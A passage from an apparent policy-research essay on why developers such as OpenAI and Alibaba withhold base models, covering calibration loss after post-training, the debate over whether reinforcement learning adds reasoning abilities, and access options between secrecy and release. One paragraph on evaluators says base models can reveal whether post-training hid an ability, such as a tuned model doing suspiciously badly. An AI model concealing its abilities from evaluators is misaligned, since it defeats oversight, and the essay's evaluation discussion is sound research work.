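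In both decisions where OpenAI gets a "good" rating, the reason that fits is the one it gave. It cited misuse for GPT-2 and declining usage for davinci-002. This is a reason to take its explanations seriously, at least when it gives a specific reason for a specific model.

OpenAI replaced davinci with another base model, but it replaced code-davinci-002, the stronger of the two, with tuned models. Low demand doesn't explain this difference well, because researchers had been using code-davinci-002 heavily. A developer worried about misuse would be more reluctant to offer a new version of the stronger base model, and so would one that didn't want rivals studying the model behind GPT-3.5. The difference suggests that OpenAI had some reason besides simplifying its product line, but it doesn't show whether that reason was misuse, competition or something else.

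GPT-4-base is a weaker test of the competition explanation than its rating implies. Because OpenAI kept the weights, it could give a few academics access with very little risk of helping competitors, and it could screen out applicants who worked for rivals. By 2026, OpenAI's standard research programme had stopped offering GPT-4-base, even though anyone could download DeepSeek's V4-Pro-Base, which is almost certainly more capable. Concern about misuse does not easily explain this. OpenAI may simply have found GPT-4-base too much trouble to keep running.

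Concern about misuse is a poor explanation for why Alibaba withheld two Qwen3 base models, because it published the tuned versions of both, and anyone can remove those versions' refusals. Competition is a better explanation for the period when the models were new, but it explains less well why Alibaba kept withholding the 32-billion-parameter base after releasing newer and stronger models.

### Limits of the test

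The motives overlap too much to identify one cause from the ratings. A company's most capable model is usually both its most dangerous and its most commercially valuable, so either safety or profit could explain why the company restricts access to it. Giving researchers access could be a safety measure, but it also brings the company goodwill and free testing. Altman's email shows that even the prediction about secrecy can fail, since a company may publish a model to weaken its rivals.

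A single decision can also serve several purposes. OpenAI gave two reasons for withholding GPT-4's details. Retiring code-davinci-002 may have freed up processors, simplified the company's product range and removed a model that did not refuse requests. People at the company may also have supported the same decision for different reasons.

A developer's silence about a possible motive is weak evidence for or against it. OpenAI didn't mention misuse when it retired its base models, but a company has little reason to tell paying customers that the product they have been using is dangerous. Sutskever didn't answer the question about pirated data, but that doesn't show that concern about copyright drove OpenAI's secrecy. Alibaba apparently hasn't explained why it didn't release some Qwen3 base models, which is as consistent with indifference as with a secret plan.

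The sample is only five decisions, and four are OpenAI's, made as it grew from a research lab with no products into one of the world's largest AI companies. The ratings are also judgments made in hindsight. Someone who gave more weight to how few people got access to GPT-4-base could reasonably rate competition as a good fit for that decision.

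## What does withholding cost researchers, and what lies between secrecy and full release?

When a developer withholds a base model, outside researchers can study only the finished model and have no earlier version to compare it to. They can't measure how post-training changed the model's confidence in its answers, or tell whether post-training added new abilities or brought out existing ones.

### What post-training did to GPT-4's confidence

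A model is well calibrated if the probabilities it assigns match how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the answers to which it assigns an 80% probability should be correct.

Calibration is easiest to measure on multiple-choice questions, because the model assigns a probability to each answer letter. Researchers sort the answers into bins by probability, then compare each bin's average probability with the share of its answers that were correct. When Nori and colleagues did this with medical exam questions, GPT-4's answers with an average probability of 0.96 were correct 93% of the time, compared with only 55% for GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability.

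The expected calibration error (ECE) combines the bins into one number:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, and N is the total. In an invented example, a model gives 600 answers with an average probability of 90%, and 84% of them are correct. It gives another 400 answers with an average probability of 50%, and 49% of those are correct. The error is 0.6 × 0.06 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.04, so the probabilities are off by four percentage points on average.

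OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* shows that GPT-4's calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, rose from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 afterwards on part of the MMLU exam. Accuracy scores alone would not have shown this, since the two versions did about equally well on the report's multiple-choice exams.

OpenAI's comparison covers one model and one kind of test, and it doesn't show which part of post-training made calibration worse. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) provides some evidence from open models. It compares three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model: Mistral's base, a version with supervised fine-tuning, and a version that also went through direct preference optimisation. The last was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning both penalise departures from the true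 probabilities, including overconfidence, but preference training doesn't.

The same study also measures calibration on free-form answers by treating differently worded answers that share a meaning as the same answer. Base models were well calibrated here too, even those with a billion parameters or fewer.

Developers could probably restore much of the calibration that tuned models lose if they measured the loss. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a model trained for high scores learns to guess confidently. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), further supervised fine-tuning restored good calibration to Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had lost it during reinforcement learning. Researchers can make this repair without the base model, but they need the base model to check whether the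 repaired model is as well calibrated.

A base model can also help correct problems in its tuned counterpart. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) uses one to correct the tuned model's confidence without changing either model's weights. Only the developer can try this method on a closed model.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

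R1-Zero showed that reinforcement learning could make a base model much better at mathematics, but it did not show whether the model had learned anything new. If reinforcement learning mainly brings out existing abilities, tests on a base model could help predict what the finished model can do.

Most of the research relies on a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then:

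pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 2% of its attempts. Given 128 tries, it has a 92% chance of solving each one at least once. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first problem in 60% of its attempts but never solves the second. Its average success rate has risen from 2% to 30% on a single try, but fallen from 92% to 50% over 128 tries.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 base models with versions that other teams had trained by reinforcement learning, using six sets of mathematics problems. The trained models did better when given one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model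 led by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts.

A model can reach a right answer through bad reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to some of the hardest problems. The base model had at least one properly reasoned solution to 24 of the 25 GSM8K problems they checked. They also found that the base model assigned high probabilities to the trained model's solutions, which is what we would expect if it could have written them itself.

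Reinforcement learning also makes a model's output less varied, which might by itself explain why the trained model gains less from extra attempts. To test this, Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is, until its output was as varied as the base model's. Its scores improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so the loss of variety explains only part of the result.

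They ran similar comparisons on programming and visual problems, but most of those models had started from tuned versions. Those results show what reinforcement learning adds to an already tuned model rather than to a base model.

#### The reply about lucky answers

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argued that pass@k overstates base models' reasoning ability. Answers on the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model with 1,024 attempts can get some right by luck. The researchers counted an attempt as successful only if its reasoning was also correct, and had another 8-billion-parameter model check each solution several times.

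On this stricter measure, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model never caught up with its DAPO-trained version on AIME 2024 or 2025, even at 1,024 attempts. The 2025 result is more convincing because that competition took place after the base model's training data ended. The base model soon caught up on two easier problem sets, and reinforcement learning brought no improvement on Minerva.

Wen and colleagues also explain how rewarding only final answers can improve reasoning. Suppose sound reasoning gives the right answer with probability α, flawed reasoning does so with a lower probability β, and a share p of the model's attempts are sound. Under the group comparison DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, the average advantages are:

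- sound attempts: (1 − p)(α − β) / σ
- flawed attempts: −p(α − β) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The first is positive and the second negative, so training makes sound reasoning more common. This depends on α being greater than β. If a model has picked up a bad habit that happens to give right answers, training can strengthen the habit.

The two teams disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. A base model may be able to solve most of the problems by reasoning, but do so too rarely to match the trained model. Yue and colleagues manually checked the reasoning on only a few AIME problems, while Wen and colleagues checked far more solutions but relied on a fallible judge and mainly on one pair of models.

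#### When reinforcement learning helps

Researchers can't tell what a base model has already learned if they don't know its training data. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) avoided this problem by pretraining their own 100-million-parameter models on 10 billion tokens of artificial arithmetic problems that took 2 to 10 steps to solve. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning with problems of different lengths.

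On problems of up to 10 steps, reinforcement learning improved the model's first attempt but not its pass@128. On longer problems it raised pass@128 by up to 42%, provided the training problems were slightly harder than those the model had mastered. Training on much harder problems did not reliably help. Zhang and colleagues also found that a model could apply its skills to a new kind of story problem if simple examples of that kind made up at least 1% of its pretraining data, but not if they were 0.1% or less.

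This explains much of the earlier disagreement. Standard mathematics tests resemble material that models meet in pretraining, so reinforcement learning has little to add beyond reliability. Later studies mostly agree:

- *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model got wrong when it always chose the likeliest next token, but got right after reinforcement learning. With 64 random attempts at each, the base model solved all 29, though longer training did bring a modest real gain in reasoning.
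- *Select and Improve* (2026) taught models to reason forwards from the facts, backwards from the goal, or in both ways. Reinforcement learning helped the third model choose the right method for each problem, but didn't teach the others the method they lacked.
- *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) raised pass@256 above the base model's for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. Its method includes guidance from a teacher model, however, and Yue and colleagues had already found that distillation from a stronger model can add abilities.

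Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, suggests measuring whether a base model ever produces a complete solution and whether it can perform each step separately before training it further. In experiments on three small models, some could perform every step but never combined them, so reinforcement learning had no success to reward and did not help. A modest amount of training on combined steps fixed this. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) likewise found that base models with higher pass@k generally did better after reinforcement learning.

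These experiments use small or medium-sized models, mostly on mathematics. Leading developers train much larger models for longer, often on tasks that use software tools, and may get different results. Outsiders can't check this without those developers' base models.

### How well do open base models substitute for closed ones?

Almost all of this research used open base models, so withholding by closed developers hasn't stopped it. Open weights are better than hosted access for repeatable experiments because, as Solaiman and colleagues note, someone who runs a model locally always has the same version. The Codex dispute would not have arisen over a model that researchers could download. Casper and colleagues credit DeepSeek's release of R1 with making independent safety research possible on a model close to the most advanced ones.

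Researchers want to generalise from these models to others, which is hard when the training data is undisclosed. Much of the work on reinforcement learning uses Qwen2.5, whose pretraining data included question-and-answer pairs. If a Qwen base model can already reason through a problem, it may have learned to do so from ordinary text or from material that Alibaba added for the purpose. On the easier tests, Wen and colleagues couldn't tell whether Qwen2.5 was solving problems or remembering them, because they didn't know what was in its training data.

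The choice of base model can reverse a result. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes OctoThinker, a project in which the same reinforcement learning recipe worked well on Qwen but failed on Llama. The guide attributes this to Qwen's midtraining, which had already taught it to check and correct its work. Yue and colleagues, however, found that reinforcement learning did improve Llama 3.1 8B's performance on single attempts. Still, researchers need to test a result from one model family on another before applying it to GPT or Claude.

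Researchers can avoid the problem of unknown data by using Olmo 3, whose training data is public, or by training small models themselves, as Zhang and colleagues did. They know exactly what these models were trained on, but the models are further from the most capable ones. The largest open base models are closer but expensive to run and fine-tune. Solaiman and colleagues estimated that the processors needed to run DeepSeek-V3 cost at least $256,000. Fully fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B takes 3.25 terabytes of memory, about four times what it takes to load the model at its original precision.

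Open base models are good substitutes for closed ones when researchers want to study how language models work in general. But researchers can't use open models to answer questions about a particular closed model, such as whether its post-training removed a dangerous ability or only made it harder to detect.

### What access each experiment needs

A researcher doesn't always need the weights. The table shows what each kind of experiment requires from the base model.

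| Experiment | What the researcher needs |
|---|---|
| Calibration on multiple-choice questions | Probabilities for the answer letters |
| Calibration on free-form answers | Many sampled answers to each question |
| pass@k | Hundreds or thousands of sampled answers to each problem |
| Whether the base could have written a tuned model's answer | Probabilities for every token of a text the researcher supplies |
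| Reinforcement learning from the base | Weights, or a service that trains the model on request |
| Study of the model's internal workings | Weights, or a way to run code on the machine that holds them |
| When an ability first appeared | Checkpoints from partway through pretraining |
| Whether a model is reasoning or remembering | A way to search the training data |

Hosted access can cover the first four, but only if the developer provides token probabilities. An auditor limited to queries can see how a model responds to the prompts they try, but can't examine the internal computation behind an answer or retrain the model to see what else it could do.

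### Five intermediate options

Developers have several choices between keeping a base model secret and publishing it.

| Option | Research it permits | Risks that remain | Who pays | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated hosted access | Sampling, and calibration if it includes probabilities | Misuse by an approved user, and copying from outputs | Developer, or users by the token | GPT-4-base, from 2023 |
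| Access inside a secure facility | Also retraining and study of internal workings | Theft by an insider, and exposure of trade secrets | Developer or a public funder | No well-known case for a base model |
| Access for government or independent evaluators | Whatever the evaluator's agreement allows | Leaks, though from few people | Developer or government | Outside tests of GPT-4 before release, though not necessarily of its base |
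| Delayed publication | Everything that needs only weights | Irreversible misuse, and help to rivals | Whoever runs the model | GPT-2, published in full after nine months |
| Archive with guaranteed access | Repetition of earlier experiments | Much the same as for hosted access | Developer or the archive's funder | Partial: code-davinci-002, kept for researchers without a guarantee |

Gated hosted access is the easiest to arrange, because it uses systems the developer already runs. Returning probabilities makes it much more useful, but a rival can also learn more about the model from them. Solaiman and colleagues list theft of information about a model among the risks of an API. A developer could limit this risk by capping each account's queries or by returning probabilities for only a few tokens at a time.

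Price can limit researchers as much as lack of permission. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, and Yue and colleagues allowed answers of up to 16,384 tokens. At 1,024 attempts per problem, a model could write up to 503 million tokens. Solaiman and colleagues report that GPT-4's output cost $30 per million tokens in early 2025, so the test could have cost about $15,000. OpenAI's standard research grant is at most $1,000 in credits. Most answers would be shorter than the limit, but a serious study would use more than one set of problems.

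A secure facility would let researchers work directly with weights they couldn't take away. They would bring their own code and run it on isolated machines, and staff would check the results before researchers took them out. Statistical agencies already give researchers access to confidential records in a similar way. This would avoid the mistake Meta made with LLaMA when it sent approved applicants their own copies of the weights.

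The main difficulty is computing power. When Wen and colleagues repeated DAPO's training on a 32-billion-parameter model, they used 32 processors for over two weeks. A larger model would need far more computing power, and someone would have to decide which projects deserved it. The developer could instead run researchers' code itself and send back the results. That would better protect its secrets, but researchers checking the developer's claims would have to trust it to run their tests correctly.

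Government and independent evaluators usually want to know whether a model is dangerous, and a helpful-only model suits most of their tests better than a base model. The base model would be useful when a tuned model does suspiciously badly on a task. If the base model succeeds within a few hundred attempts, post-training has probably hidden the ability rather than removed it. A failure is less conclusive, because Zhang and colleagues showed that further training can sometimes add abilities. Evaluators bound by confidentiality agreements may be unable to publish, in which case their access does little to help other researchers.

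Delayed publication supports the widest range of research, though on an older model. Casper and colleagues list staged deployment among the open technical problems for open-weight models, because limited access lets a developer discover unexpected uses while it can still change its plans. A developer could promise to publish a base model after a fixed period, or once open models match it on agreed tests. The second rule tracks marginal risk better, but gives the developer more room to argue that the condition hasn't been met.

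Some reasons to withhold a base model remain after a newer model replaces it. Misuse and competition usually become weaker reasons as other models improve, but memorised books remain in the weights. The company may also still be using the old base, as Z.ai did when it made GLM-5.3 from the same base as GLM-5.2. Publishing an old model doesn't necessarily help research that needs the base, either. xAI released Grok 2's weights in August 2025, six months after it announced Grok 3, but only those of the tuned version.

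An archive of base models is the best protection for published research. Storing the models is cheap, since even DeepSeek's V4-Pro-Base takes up only about 1.6 terabytes. The greater expense is keeping processors and working software available for people who want to repeat an experiment. For comparison, OpenAI has committed more than $250 million to outside scientific research through 2027, according to Axios. The processors for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would cost about 0.1% of that, not counting staff and electricity.

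To be useful, the guarantee would have to specify an exact model version and a minimum period of access, and let new teams apply to check old results. OpenAI's extension for code-davinci-002 did none of this reliably. It lasted about nine months, and many papers take longer than that to go from first experiment to publication.
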